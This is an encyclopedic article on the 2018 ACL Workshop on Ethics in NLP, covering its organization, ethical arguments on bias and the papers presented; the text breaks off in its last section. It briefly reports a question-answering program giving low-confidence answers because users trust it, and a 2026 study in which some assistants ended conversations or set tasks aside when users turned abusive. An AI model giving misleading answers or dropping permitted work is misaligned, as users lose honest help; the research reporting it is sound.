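# The Second Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (New Orleans, 2018)

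## How the workshop was organized and what happened on the day

The Second ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (EthNLP) took place in New Orleans on Tuesday, 5 June 2018. Natural language processing, or NLP, is the part of computer science that builds systems to analyse or produce human language, such as machine translation, voice assistants and programs that sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The workshop brought people from that field together with philosophers and social scientists to discuss how these systems affect people. The first workshop was held in Valencia in April 2017. The philosopher Mark Alfano and the computer scientists Dirk Hovy, Margaret Mitchell and Michael Strube organized the second.

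The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP, runs conferences and publishes their papers. Its North American chapter, NAACL, holds a conference of the same name. Several workshops run alongside such a conference. These are small, specialised meetings with their own organizers and reviewers, and anyone who wants to repeat one must submit a new proposal. A paper in a workshop's proceedings counts as a publication, which can be awkward for scholars from other disciplines. The organizers explained in the call for papers for Valencia, the ACL's *First Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, that some journals refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere. Both editions therefore offered a non-archival option, which let authors present a paper at the meeting and keep it out of the proceedings.

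### Why ethics had become a topic

For a long time NLP researchers had little reason to think about research ethics. In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) tried to explain why, and why that had changed. (Shannon Spruit worked on the ethics of technology at Delft and later co-organized the Valencia workshop.) Medicine drew up rules for experiments after the Nuremberg trials, and research institutions now apply such rules through review boards, which approve or reject studies on human subjects. NLP mostly escaped this review because it used existing text, typically newspaper articles and novels, whose authors were far removed from the research. Researchers then began to use social media posts, which are written by living people whom the results can affect.

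Hovy and Spruit also argued that people speak and write as members of groups, in a particular place and time, and that traces of this remain in the text. A program can use those traces to predict things about the writer that the writer never meant to reveal. Yet when Hovy and Spruit searched the ACL's online archive for words beginning with "ethic", they got three results, including a panel discussion and a book review. Strube also looked to medicine for a model. In *The Dark Side of Natural Language Processing*, a 2017 notice from his employer, the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies, he argued that computational linguists should keep to the standards of medical research and know how others could misuse their work.

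The archive search understates the activity in this area, especially in France. *Journée d'étude Éthique et TAL* (Fort, 2014) introduced a French study day on ethics and NLP on 22 November 2014. The following June, a one-day workshop called ETeRNAL met in Caen. It was one of five workshops at the French NLP conference listed in TALN's booklet, *22e Traitement Automatique des Langues Naturelles* (2015). Its call, *Workshop on NLP and Ethics* (Fort, 2015), invited papers on topics including sensitive data and crowd-sourcing, and raised the question of whether NLP researchers should act as whistle-blowers. ETHI-CA² followed on 24 May 2016 in Slovenia, at LREC, a conference on language resources. In LREC's *ETHI-CA² 2016*, the organizers complained of a "surprising if not shocking white spot" where workshops on ethics should have been, although one organizer, Joseph Mariani, had sat on ETeRNAL's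 scientific committee.

EthNLP was the first ACL workshop on ethics, but not the first workshop on ethics in NLP. The French effort also contributed to it, as two of ETeRNAL's three organizers, Gilles Adda and Karën Fort, served on the programme committee for Valencia. Course slides from the University of Washington's *Societal Impact of NLP* credit Hovy and Spruit's paper with raising awareness in "English-language NLP circles", and the qualifier "English-language" seems right.

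### The six topics of the call

The organizers set a deadline of 15 March 2018 and, in the ACL's *Final Call for Papers*, asked for work on the same six topics as the year before. Four of them (exclusion, overgeneralization, exposure and dual use) come from Hovy and Spruit's paper, which is also the best source for what the terms mean.

Exclusion starts with the data, because any collection of texts over-represents some kinds of people. A model trained on it treats all language as though those people had written it, so it works less well for everyone else. Hovy and Spruit pointed to studies in which the best models of the time were significantly less accurate on the language of young people and ethnic minorities. One simple remedy is to remove some of the over-represented group's text before training.

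Overgeneralization arises from the model, when its inferences about people go beyond the evidence. A program that predicts users' ages from their writing might congratulate someone on their retirement when they turn 30, which would bother few people. But with suitable training data, the same method can predict sexual orientation or religion, where mistakes are serious. Hovy and Spruit proposed that developers ask whether a false answer would be worse than none. If it would, they can set a confidence threshold below which the program gives no answer.

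Exposure depends on what researchers choose to study. If paper after paper reported that one group's language was hard to process, readers might start to see the group itself as difficult or abnormal. Neglecting a language also does harm. In a sample of Twitter posts from 2013, Hovy and Spruit found that 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up, used to teach programs to parse. They suggested choosing projects more carefully but offered no technical fix for exposure, and they conceded that researchers might recognize the problem only in hindsight.

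Dual use means that a technology built for good purposes also serves harmful ones. The statistical study of writing style can establish who wrote a historical document, but also expose the identity of a political dissident. Methods that detect fake reviews can also generate them. Hovy and Spruit doubted that individual researchers could do much about this and called for a joint effort by the field. In the call for papers, the organizers also listed the close ties between NLP research and the interests of government and industry under dual use.

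The remaining topics were bias and privacy. The organizers gave two examples of bias, implicit bias and reporting bias. Reporting bias arises because people write about the remarkable and leave out the ordinary, so a program that learns about the world from text overestimates how common remarkable things are. In Valencia, Rachael Tatman had presented a poster on another example, gender and dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions. Hovy and Spruit had deliberately left out privacy because it is a problem for all the data sciences. The workshops' organizers included it, with examples such as anonymizing biomedical documents and protecting data labeled for emotion.

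In the 2017 call for papers, the organizers ruled out general questions of academic ethics, such as conflicts of interest or blind reviewing, unless NLP technology could help with them. The 2018 call has no such restriction, and one of the three papers at New Orleans was about the oversight of research.

### A smaller second edition

The figures below come from the front matter of the ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* proceedings for 2017 and 2018. The durations are sums of the time slots in the printed programmes.

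| | Valencia, 4 April 2017 | New Orleans, 5 June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Host conference | EACL (the ACL's European chapter) | NAACL |
| Organizers | 6 | 4 |
| Invited speakers | 4 | 5 |
| Papers on the programme | 13 (4 talks, 8 posters, 1 demonstration) | 3 (all talks) |
| Papers in the proceedings | 13 | 2 |
| Time for invited talks | 2 h 20 min | 3 h 45 min |
| Time for papers, with their discussion | 2 h 50 min | 1 h 15 min |
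| Time for panel or roundtables | 35 min | 1 h 15 min |

The ACL's online archive lists 14 and 3 papers on its page *Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (EthNLP)*, one more in each year than these numbers, because it counts the front matter of each volume as an item. The paper missing from the 2018 volume is by Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad, who presumably took the non-archival option.

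In their introduction, the 2018 organizers wrote that they had received fewer submissions than in the previous year. They gave no reason and no totals for either year, so there is no way to work out how selective the workshop was, or whether it had three talks because papers were short or because the organizers chose to give the time to something else. Eighteen people with a paper at Valencia sat on the programme committee for New Orleans, which suggests that some of the earlier authors were still interested, though reviewing is a smaller commitment than writing a new paper.

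Hovy, Mitchell and Strube stayed on as organizers from 2017, while Spruit, Emily Bender and Hanna Wallach did not return. Alfano, the only new organizer, had served on the 2017 programme committee, as had two of the 2018 invited speakers, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Francien Dechesne.

### The programme of 5 June

The day began at nine with a 15-minute welcome. The three contributed papers followed, with 25 minutes each, and were over by half past ten. Allen Schmaltz spoke on plain-language summaries and safety notes for research papers. The other two slots were for Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser's study of how voice assistants respond to sexual harassment, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study of gender and race bias in about two hundred programs that rate the emotional tone of text.

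Five 45-minute invited talks took up most of the rest of the day, with two before lunch, two after it and one from 17:15 to 18:00, at the end. The speakers were Amanda Stent of Bloomberg, also one of that year's two NAACL programme chairs; Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at the University of Utah; Oisín Deery, a philosopher at Monash University; Katherine Bailey, a machine-learning researcher at the software company Acquia; and Dechesne, of Leiden Law School. The printed programme lists each slot only as "Invited Talk", so the order of the speakers is unknown. No titles, slides or recordings seem to be public. A biographical note on Bailey in *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) mentions an invitation to speak at NAACL but gives no details of the talk.

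The organizers set aside an hour from 16:00, between the fourth and fifth talks, for "science cafe" roundtable discussions, followed by 15 minutes for a reaction. The format was new. At the first workshop, in Valencia, each talk had a discussant from outside the authors' field, and the programme ended with a panel. The organizers considered that edition a success and wanted more room for interactive sessions at the next. Roundtables suit a mixed audience, since a philosopher who would not address a room of engineers may well speak at a table of eight. No published account records what the tables discussed, who gave the reaction or what it was, so it is unclear whether the format worked.

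In their introduction to the 2018 ACL proceedings, the organizers list a panel discussion among the day's events and thank the panelists. The call had also advertised panels with NLP researchers, ethicists, lawyers and people from industry, and had invited posters. But the printed programme lists no panel and no posters. Perhaps the 15-minute reaction was the panel under another name, or perhaps the plan changed after the organizers wrote the introduction. The mention of a panel may also be left over from the 2017 introduction, which parts of the 2018 text follow closely. The list of issues that the submissions supposedly addressed, from overgeneralization to fairness, is word for word the same in both years, so it is poor evidence of what people submitted in 2018.

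Bloomberg, Google and HITS sponsored the workshop, as they had the first one. Each employed someone who helped organize the workshop or was on its programme: Stent at Bloomberg, Mitchell at Google and Strube at HITS. These ties are relevant because the workshop's call raised the question of industry's closeness to research, but nothing on record suggests that the sponsors had a say in the content. For the first time, the organizers could also award scholarships, over $5,000 in all, which allowed several students to attend.

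### Ethics elsewhere at NAACL 2018

The conference that hosted the workshop was the largest NAACL up to then, with about 1,350 registrants according to the minutes of NAACL (2018). There is no record of how many of them came to EthNLP. It competed with eight other workshops scheduled for the same Tuesday, according to Meteer's *Workshop List*, published before the conference. These included one on clinical psychology and one on educational technology, whose audiences might easily have overlapped with that of an ethics workshop. Ethics was also not an obvious topic for attracting a large audience if, as the ACL's business manager, Priscilla Rasmussen, had told the NAACL board two days earlier, attendance at workshops and tutorials depended heavily on how closely they were associated with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

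Ethics was on the conference's agenda twice more that week. On Friday, 1 June, Yulia Tsvetkov, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Rob Voigt taught an afternoon tutorial, for which they expected about fifty people. *Socially Responsible NLP* (Tsvetkov, Prabhakaran and Voigt, 2018), the plan for the tutorial, covers the history of medical and psychological experiments, ways to find and reduce bias in models, and the detection of hate speech and condescension. The presenters also promised a checklist of common pitfalls, such as collecting data from too narrow a group of people.

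The conference's industry track also had a panel on ethics. NAACL's *Industry Panels* gives its subject as bias that laboratory tests miss and that is discovered only once a product is in use. Hovy moderated, and the panelists were Mitchell, Prabhakaran, Barbara Plank and Mark Yatskar. Hovy and Mitchell were two of the workshop's four organizers, and their part in this panel may have made another one on the Tuesday seem less urgent, though this is a guess. Everyone who taught the tutorial or spoke on the industry panel came from NLP or a neighbouring part of computer science, while the workshop's speakers included a philosopher and a researcher from a law school.

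## What philosophers contributed

The 2018 workshop can look more philosophical than the first one, held in Valencia. Alfano, who then held posts at Delft University of Technology and the Australian Catholic University, had joined the organizers. Two of the five invited speakers worked on philosophical questions. Deery is a philosopher, and Dechesne studies the ethics of information technology. Judging by their biographies in the ACL proceedings, none of the four invited speakers in Valencia was a professional philosopher. Graeme Hirst and Jason Baldridge worked on NLP, Quirine Eijkman on security and human rights, and Joanna Bryson on artificial intelligence, including its ethics.

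Philosophers had been involved since the first workshop, held in Valencia in 2017. The organizers welcomed participants from philosophy that year, and in the 2018 ACL proceedings they were pleased to have them "again". Alfano and Dechesne had both reviewed papers for Valencia. Spruit, who co-organized that edition, had degrees in biomedical sciences and medical anthropology and a PhD in the philosophy of technology, according to *Shannon Spruit*, a profile by the Dutch research network 4TU.Ethics and Technology. Spruit's thesis, *Managing the uncertain risks of nanoparticles* (2017), came out of Delft's Ethics & Philosophy of Technology group, to which Alfano also belonged. Spruit left the organizing team for the second workshop and Alfano joined it. Philosophers' share of the team rose from one in six to one in four only because the team shrank.

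Philosophers gave one more invited talk in 2018 than at the first workshop, or two more if Dechesne counts as a philosopher. None of the three 2018 talks from submitted papers was based on a philosophy paper. Both editions had a non-archival option, so that option is not evidence of a change.

### Organizers and speakers

Of the other organizers, Hovy had studied how a writer's age and gender affect language technology. In 2019, Mitchell proposed "model cards", short documents that accompany a machine-learning model and describe it for users.

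Of the invited computer scientists, Venkatasubramanian had the closest ties to ethics research, as a founding member of FAT*, an organization and workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency. Stent specialized in dialogue and text generation but had also worked on factuality and inclusiveness. Bailey was developing few-shot learning, which lets a program learn from a few examples, and had given talks on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Dechesne studied the harm that decisions based on data analysis can do and how to design ways to hold people accountable for it. Deery had published on free will and on how machine learning affects ethical decisions.

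### Alfano's work on obituaries

Alfano both used NLP and wrote about its ethics. In *Identifying Virtues and Values Through Obituary Data-Mining*, Alfano, Higgins and Levernier (2017) studied what ordinary people value by looking at what they write about the dead. Obituaries are short and usually written by someone who knew the person. They are also favourable by convention, so the traits they mention are probably ones the writer admires. Philosophers often study people's values by asking them about invented cases, such as runaway trolleys.

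The three researchers first read 930 obituaries from local newspapers in four American cities and noted every trait mentioned. They drew the traits as a network, linking any two that occurred in the same obituary. In a second study, they did the same with 74 New York Times obituaries. For the third, they collected 13,209 obituaries that mentioned a particular university. After software removed the common words, they picked out the remaining terms that could describe a person, which left a network of 910 terms.

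In the local papers, writers tended to praise women for care and domestic life and men for their public roles. They also mentioned volunteering, a sense of humour and being a sports fan, although moral philosophers had written little about any of these. Alfano and colleagues called such traits "candidate" virtues. The qualifier is needed because counting what people praise does not establish that they are right to praise it. The network software had no significance tests, so the researchers could not tell whether the differences between their networks were due to chance.

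Markowitz and colleagues (2025) have since applied the idea to 30 years of obituaries in *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*, using nearly 3,000 times as many as Alfano's largest sample. Tradition appeared in over 80% of them and benevolence in about 76%, according to PsyPost's *Scientists analyzed 38 million obituaries and found a hidden story*, while power appeared in less than a quarter.

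On the web page of the *Value Mining Project*, Alfano lists studies of obituaries, of Nietzsche's writings, and of the praise that Islamic State magazines gave to dead fighters. He also lists a 2013 chapter on the ethics of "morality mining", which he wrote with Markus Christen and Daniel Lapsley four years before the first EthNLP.

*Ethical pitfalls for natural language processing in psychology*, a later chapter by Alfano, Sullivan and Ebrahimi Fard, is closer to the workshop's topics. It appeared in Guilford Press' *Handbook of Language Analysis in Psychology* (2022) and follows a research project from collecting texts to using the results. Some of the pitfalls are practical. Study participants may normally withdraw later, but once a model has learned from their text, researchers generally cannot remove its influence without retraining the model. Low pay is another pitfall. In a survey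 the chapter cites, American workers who labeled data and did similar small tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned a median of $4.65 an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25.

Other pitfalls lie in interpreting results. Suppose a company trains a program on the CVs of its own staff, ranked by how often each person was promoted. The program will favour applicants who resemble those whom past managers promoted. Its developers might label this group "leadership material", but Alfano and colleagues point out that someone else could label the same CVs "beneficiaries of the racist patriarchy". The company can't tell from the data which label is right, yet what it does next depends on the answer. NLP can show people as they are, they argue, but learning from text how people should be would require "a corpus of documents written by saints".

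### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey based an argument on this distinction between how things are and how they ought to be. They explain the distinction at length because, in their experience, people in machine learning do not know it but find it useful once they do. They published the argument four years after the workshop, and there is no record of either presenting it in New Orleans, though they gave a joint talk at Google in 2018.

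A system is descriptively accurate, in Deery and Bailey's terms, if it represents something as it is, and normatively correct if it represents the world as it ought to be. People expect only accuracy from a camera. An imaginary "iBlur" camera that blurred out anything immoral would hide a robber's face, which is exactly what the police need to see. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn from what people write, and people write sexist and racist things.
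2. A model that is accurate about how people use language will therefore reproduce some of that bias.
3. Leaving the bias in can spread it. The model's output may reach many more people than the original texts did, and what those people go on to write may become training data for other models.
4. Taking the bias out makes the model less accurate about actual usage, and can hide information that people need in order to recognize an injustice or hold someone to account.

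Developers of an accurate model therefore face an ethical drawback whether or not they remove the bias. For the second premise, Deery and Bailey rely on word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. One well-known set of embeddings completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker". This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Deery and Bailey acknowledge in a footnote, some programs for solving such analogies cannot return any of the words in the question, so "computer programmer" was never a possible answer. The premise does not depend on this test, however, since a model that learns which words occur together will also learn that "she" is common near "nurse".

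The fourth premise is more convincing for some uses than for others. A program that captions a politician's speech must reproduce a sexist remark, or viewers will not know what the politician said. But a chatbot should never make such a remark when asked how wives should behave. Deery and Bailey therefore suggest leaving the model alone in many cases and controlling its output to suit the application. Sometimes accuracy and fairness do not conflict. When Google Translate put "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English, it changed "he" to "she", which was both biased and inaccurate.

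The main objection comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender (a co-organizer of the Valencia workshop), Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that the text used to train large models under-represents marginalized people and over-represents racist and misogynistic views. If so, the models are not accurate about language use in general, and nobody can defend their bias as an unavoidable result of accuracy. Deery and Bailey reply that a model may still be accurate about the websites its text came from. They add that even a model trained on everything anyone had ever written would associate nurses with women, because people do.

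The reply shows that better sampling would not remove all bias, but not that any existing model is accurate enough for the dilemma to arise. Deery and Bailey accept that the dilemma requires accuracy. A developer therefore has to ask whose language a biased model records before defending it as a faithful record. When the dilemma does arise, Deery and Bailey recommend weighing drawbacks and benefits case by case, but they do not say how to compare the spread of a prejudice with the loss of information about it.

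### Did NLP take up ethical theory?

A year after the workshop, Prabhumoye, Mayfield and Black (2019) of Carnegie Mellon University complained that NLP was doing without ethical theories. In *Principled Frameworks for Evaluating Ethics in NLP Systems*, they wrote that researchers were judging whether systems "did the right thing" on measures of their own choosing, without first asking how to decide what is right. They set out two theories that researchers could use to decide. Several of the works they discussed came from the Valencia workshop.

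The generalization principle goes back to Immanuel Kant and belongs to deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties. It requires that people be able to act on their reasons consistently while assuming that everyone with the same reasons will do the same. Prabhumoye and colleagues took this to mean that a program must always make the same decision when given identical evidence, and that the evidence must be relevant to the task. The utilitarian principle concerns consequences. Each decision *i* has a gain or loss in welfare, *uᵢ*, and the best program has the highest expected total, Σ*uᵢ*.

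The two principles often lead to the same conclusion. Tatman found that YouTube captions were less accurate for women and for speakers from Scotland, which is a failure under both. But the principles lead to different conclusions about a 2015 paper in which Hovy found that programs classify the topic and sentiment of texts more accurately when given the author's age and gender. Using this information is good under the utilitarian principle because greater accuracy benefits more people, but wrong under the generalization principle because two people could submit the same text and get different results.

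This example supports the case for theory well, because accuracy and fairness had seemed compatible. The formal versions of the principles are cruder than the theories behind them. Any program without a random element gives the same answer to the same input, even if it consistently discriminates. Whether a program passes therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement of relevance, and people have to decide what is relevant. On the utilitarian side, Prabhumoye and colleagues expected overall accuracy to become the main measure of ethical fitness, but accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, however much harm it does.

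In 2019 they declined to say which theory was correct. Two of them and two new co-authors chose deontology in *Case Study* (Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues, 2020). They found it convincing in itself and thought researchers could follow universal rules more easily than they could calculate all consequences. They used two rules, the generalization principle and respect for autonomy. The second requires informed consent. For example, a person who hires an interpreter agrees to have their words translated faithfully, and the interpreter should tell them before doing anything other than that.

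One of their four case studies is a question-answering program that has low confidence in an answer but gives it anyway, because the user will trust it. They argued that if every such program did this, users would stop trusting the programs, which would remove the reason for giving the answer. They concluded that such programs should reach their answers by reasoning that users can inspect. The conclusion is sensible, but the argument depends on a prediction about users. If people went on trusting unreliable programs, the practice would no longer undermine itself, but it would be no better.

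In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) give the best count of how often NLP researchers draw on ethical theory. They searched three databases in January 2023 for terms such as "moral judgement" and "deontology", looked at up to 100 results from each, and removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. After adding eight papers from the reference lists, they had 92 on morality in NLP, including work on detecting moral values in text and building programs that give moral advice. They coded the papers by hand, and two hired annotators checked a sample of 25, with substantial agreement.

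| Of 92 papers | Number |
|---|---|
| Mention a framework or concept from moral psychology | 59 |
| Mention an ethical theory (consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics) | 26 |
| Discuss an ethical theory in more detail | 16 |
| Mention neither moral psychology nor moral philosophy | 17 |
| Do not define their moral terms | 61 |

Vida and colleagues list Alfano's obituary study among the few papers that draw on both psychology and ethical theory. They give the number of such papers as six in the text and ten in a figure, but only ten is consistent with their other totals.

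A low count of ethical theories is not a fault in itself, because researchers who describe what people value need psychology more than moral philosophy. A more serious problem is that eleven papers were presented as descriptive or applied ethics, although their models produced moral judgements about new situations. Vida and colleagues call this the is-ought problem, since many people may believe that something is right when it is not. Their best-known example is Delphi, a program meant to model people's moral judgements, which critics attacked for producing its own. They recommend that researchers build on established ethical theories, name the theory they use and keep their vocabulary consistent.

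The survey is only indirect evidence on the complaint of 2019, because Vida and colleagues counted papers that studied morality itself and left out those on the ethics of NLP in general, as most EthNLP papers were. In that wider field, Hovy and Prabhumoye, whose views of ethics might have seemed far apart, wrote a practical guide together. *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (2021) traces bias to the data, the annotation, the representation of the input, the model and the design of the research, and suggests countermeasures. Researchers can use the guide without choosing between Kantian and utilitarian ethics, which may be part of its appeal.

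In *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Talat and Blodgett (2025) described bias and fairness as "essentially contested concepts", with several definitions that sometimes conflict. They were also uncertain how well methods for measuring and reducing bias work in general. Prabhumoye and colleagues had hoped in 2019 that philosophy would give the field a common vocabulary. By Talat and Blodgett's account, the field still lacks one, at least for bias and fairness.

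## The three papers presented

Two of the three papers tested existing systems. In the third, Allen Schmaltz of Harvard University proposed a way to get researchers to describe the risks of their own systems when they publish.

### Schmaltz's proposal for safety notes

Review boards mostly do not cover NLP projects built on existing text, even when people will use the resulting program. To fill this gap, Schmaltz proposed in the ACL proceedings that papers on user-facing systems include a short Lay Summary and a short AI Safety Disclosure.

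The Lay Summary explains the work to non-specialists. Many scientific journals already had something similar. *Autism Research*, for example, asked its authors for two or three sentences on the importance of their findings. Schmaltz knew of no major NLP conference or journal that did this.

The AI Safety Disclosure would describe how a system might fail or do harm. It had no exact precedent. In it, authors could analyse inputs that lead to wrong output, but Schmaltz expected many disclosures to be more general. A paper on machine translation or summarization would need both notes. A paper on a new way of parsing sentences would not, because its output goes to other programs rather than to people. Authors would decide for themselves whether their paper qualified.

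As an example, Schmaltz wrote a Lay Summary and a disclosure for a 2017 paper on automatic grammar correction that he published with three colleagues. In the Lay Summary, he explains that the researchers adapted a model designed to translate between languages, and that it still corrects English noticeably worse than people do. In the disclosure, he warns that the system is probably not good enough for a real product, whose users would include children. The program might swap "he" and "she" or produce phrases offensive to vulnerable groups, though a filter at the end could help. Language learners might copy its mistakes, or rely on it so heavily that they learn less.

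These are all possibilities rather than findings. A developer who reads the disclosure learns what to test, but not how often the program swaps a pronoun. But the note takes little time to write, and Schmaltz thought researchers' willingness to take part would depend largely on the time required. For the same reason, both notes would be voluntary, reviewers would not see them, and workshops would try them before any conference adopted them.

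Schmaltz raised several objections to the idea. The journal *PNAS* had once tried summaries of one to two pages and found that they burdened authors and often missed the point of the paper. Schmaltz answered that researchers can learn to write for the public. Disclosures might also become boilerplate, with the same few warnings in every paper on a given task. To prevent this, researchers could maintain a growing set of inputs on which earlier systems had failed, and authors could report how their own system did on them. Some authors might have a conflict of interest and play down the risks, so Schmaltz suggested publishing the notes in a forum where other researchers could comment. There was no remedy for uneven quality, and the field would have to decide whether the notes were worth having anyway.

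The answer on boilerplate is the best of these because it would replace a warning with a measurement, but it would also take much more work, and the proposal was meant to take little. The comment forum does little about conflicts of interest as long as the notes are voluntary, since an author with something to hide can choose not to write one. Schmaltz had no trial to report, and the ethics statements and checklists that conferences later adopted are a better test of the general idea than anything in the paper.

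### How chatbots replied to sexual harassment

In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) tested how conversational systems respond when users harass them. They were concerned about the effect on people, not the systems' well-being, because most voice assistants had female-sounding names and voices, and there was some evidence that people's behaviour towards machines carries over to other people. A journalist had already run a similar test for the news site Quartz. According to Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017), the assistants mostly evaded harassment and rarely objected to it. Cercas Curry and Rieser also tested systems that learn from data, and based their prompts on what real users had said.

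They took these from the Alexa Prize 2017, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's customers. Their team had collected 360,000 conversations. They searched for profanities by keyword, separated sexual harassment from general offence by hand, and estimated that about 4% of conversations included sexually explicit content. The estimate is rough because, in a sample of 1,000 dialogues, the keyword search found only 78% of the relevant cases, and 88% of its hits were correct.

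*#MeToo*, by Cercas Curry and Rieser, exists in two versions. In the revised one, they call the Alexa Prize only "a university competition", and "Alexa" no longer appears in the title, the abstract or the name of the dataset. They still name Amazon Alexa in the introduction and in the list of systems tested. The ACL's online archive keeps the old title and gives no reason for the change.

From a random sample of the explicit messages they distilled 35 prompts of four kinds:

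- questions about gender and sexuality, such as "What is your gender?"
- sexualised comments, such as "I love watching porn"
- sexualised insults
- sexual requests and demands, such as "Will you have sex with me"

The first kind meets the definition of harassment they used, though they acknowledged that people often do not see such questions as harassment. They then gave the prompts to four types of system and collected 689 replies.

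| Type | Systems | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Alexa, Siri, Google Home, Cortana | No answer, "I don't know" or search results; direct answers to questions about gender |
| Rule-based (people wrote the replies) | Eliza, Parry, Alice, Alley | Varied; often no answer or a change of subject, and more refusals and rebukes than the other types |
| Data-driven (learned from examples) | Cleverbot, NeuralConvo, a retrieval system, the researchers' own model | Incoherent or ungrammatical; some flirtation, and some insults in return |
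| Adult-only, for comparison | Six chatbots built for sexual conversation, of which the paper names five | Flirtation, but also insults and some refusals |

Two annotators sorted the replies into 14 categories, with a kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of replies on which the annotators agreed, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 15%, for example, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that the annotators agreed on about 71% of the replies. A kappa of 0.66 is usually considered substantial agreement, but there were still many replies that one person found flirtatious and another might not. Both annotators were Western women of about the same age, and Cercas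 Curry and Rieser planned to repeat the work with a more varied group.

Of the replies, 40.5% were nonsensical, a category that includes silence, search results and "I don't know". Another 26.1% were negative, meaning that the system refused, changed the subject, told the user off or insulted them. The remaining third were positive, and most of these were flirtation by the adult-only chatbots. These totals depend on which systems were included, so the breakdown by type of system better shows what a person at home would have heard from a voice assistant. Commercial systems generally went along with the milder prompts and stopped engaging as the prompts became more offensive. Siri was the exception, as it most often told users off for insults.

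### Was biased data to blame?

Other researchers had suggested that chatbots behave badly because they learn from biased conversations. To test this, Cercas Curry and Rieser trained their own model on "clean" data from Reddit. It still produced replies that looked flirtatious, such as "How about you ask me?" when asked about the size of its breasts. They concluded that the problem lay in how people construct meaning from a reply in context, not in biased data.

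The second half of this is plausible, since a model that makes little use of context will sometimes produce flirtatious replies by accident. A later example from the same model is "Please tell me more about that!", which is harmless after most remarks but not after "I love watching porn".

The first half goes too far. It rests on one model and 20,000 pairs of messages, which is very little text for learning to hold a conversation. The filter mainly removed swear words, and people can flirt without swearing, so the data may still have been full of the behaviour in question. The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on the unfiltered data. It shows that removing profanity is not enough to prevent inappropriate replies, but it can't show that the data played no part.

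### Which replies people prefer

The 2018 study left open how a system should reply. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) took up this question in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*. They extended the list to 109 prompts, collected 2,441 replies from much the same systems, and had 472 people recruited online judge whether each reply would be acceptable in a workplace. They excluded ungrammatical or incoherent replies.

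Raters scored polite refusal highest, with an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and flirtation and insults lowest, at about 0.34. The range is narrow, and the best reply depended on the prompt. Avoiding a direct answer ranked first after a sexual demand but tenth out of twelve after a question about gender. Raters aged 45 and over ranked jokes last, while younger people rated them fairly well. The top-rated system was Alley, a chatbot for language learners, which refused politely 31% of the time, compared with 2% for Alexa.

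The low score for flirtation is partly due to the method. To weed out careless raters, Cercas Curry and Rieser removed anyone who usually gave high ratings to the adult-only chatbots, which would also have removed careful raters who didn't mind flirting. The raters were also onlookers, so their scores don't show whether a polite refusal makes an abusive user stop. The researchers hoped to study that next.

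The "clean" model did badly again. About 44% of its replies could be read as flirtatious, and it ranked alongside two of the adult-only chatbots. This time the researchers concluded, more cautiously, that systems that learn from data need better control mechanisms.

### Harassment and current chatbots

Today's assistants usually reply coherently, but they still differ greatly in how they treat abuse. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary tasks while the simulated user became steadily more insulting, though not sexually. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had permanently ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four other models never did. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 cases and always offered further help, but rarely did any work on the task in that reply. Grok 4.5 nearly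 always kept working.

The evidence on sexual messages is a little older. Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, sent 20 romantic or sexual role-play requests to four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all of them, while DeepSeek-V3 sometimes said it would keep things respectful and then wrote erotic text in the same reply. Companion chatbots were even more compliant. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, applied a simplified version of Cercas Curry and Rieser's categories to conversations users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of strongly sexual or violent messages and refused fewer than 10%. However, people post the conversations they find striking, and the automatic labels matched human ones only 61% of the time.

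More recently, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9% of their messages across 777,000 English conversations from 2023. This doesn't mean that abuse has declined since the 4% figure from 2018, because the new figure counts messages rather than conversations, includes attempts to override a model's rules, and comes from a website where people go to test models.

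### Gender and race in sentiment analysis

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018), the third paper, also tested existing systems with prepared sentences, but on a much larger scale and with a stricter comparison. It checked whether sentiment analysis programs, which rate the emotional tone of a text, give the same score to sentences that differ only in the person mentioned. A company might use such a program to decide which customer complaints to answer first, and it would be unfair if an angry man got a quicker answer than an equally angry woman.

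The systems came from a competition, SemEval-2018 Task 1, in which teams built programs to rate tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the tweet is). The organizers also gave the teams a second set of sentences to rate and revealed its purpose only afterwards, so that no team could tune its program to do well on them. Fifty teams sent in 219 sets of results. One team could enter several of the five tasks, so the "two hundred systems" in the title are not all independent.

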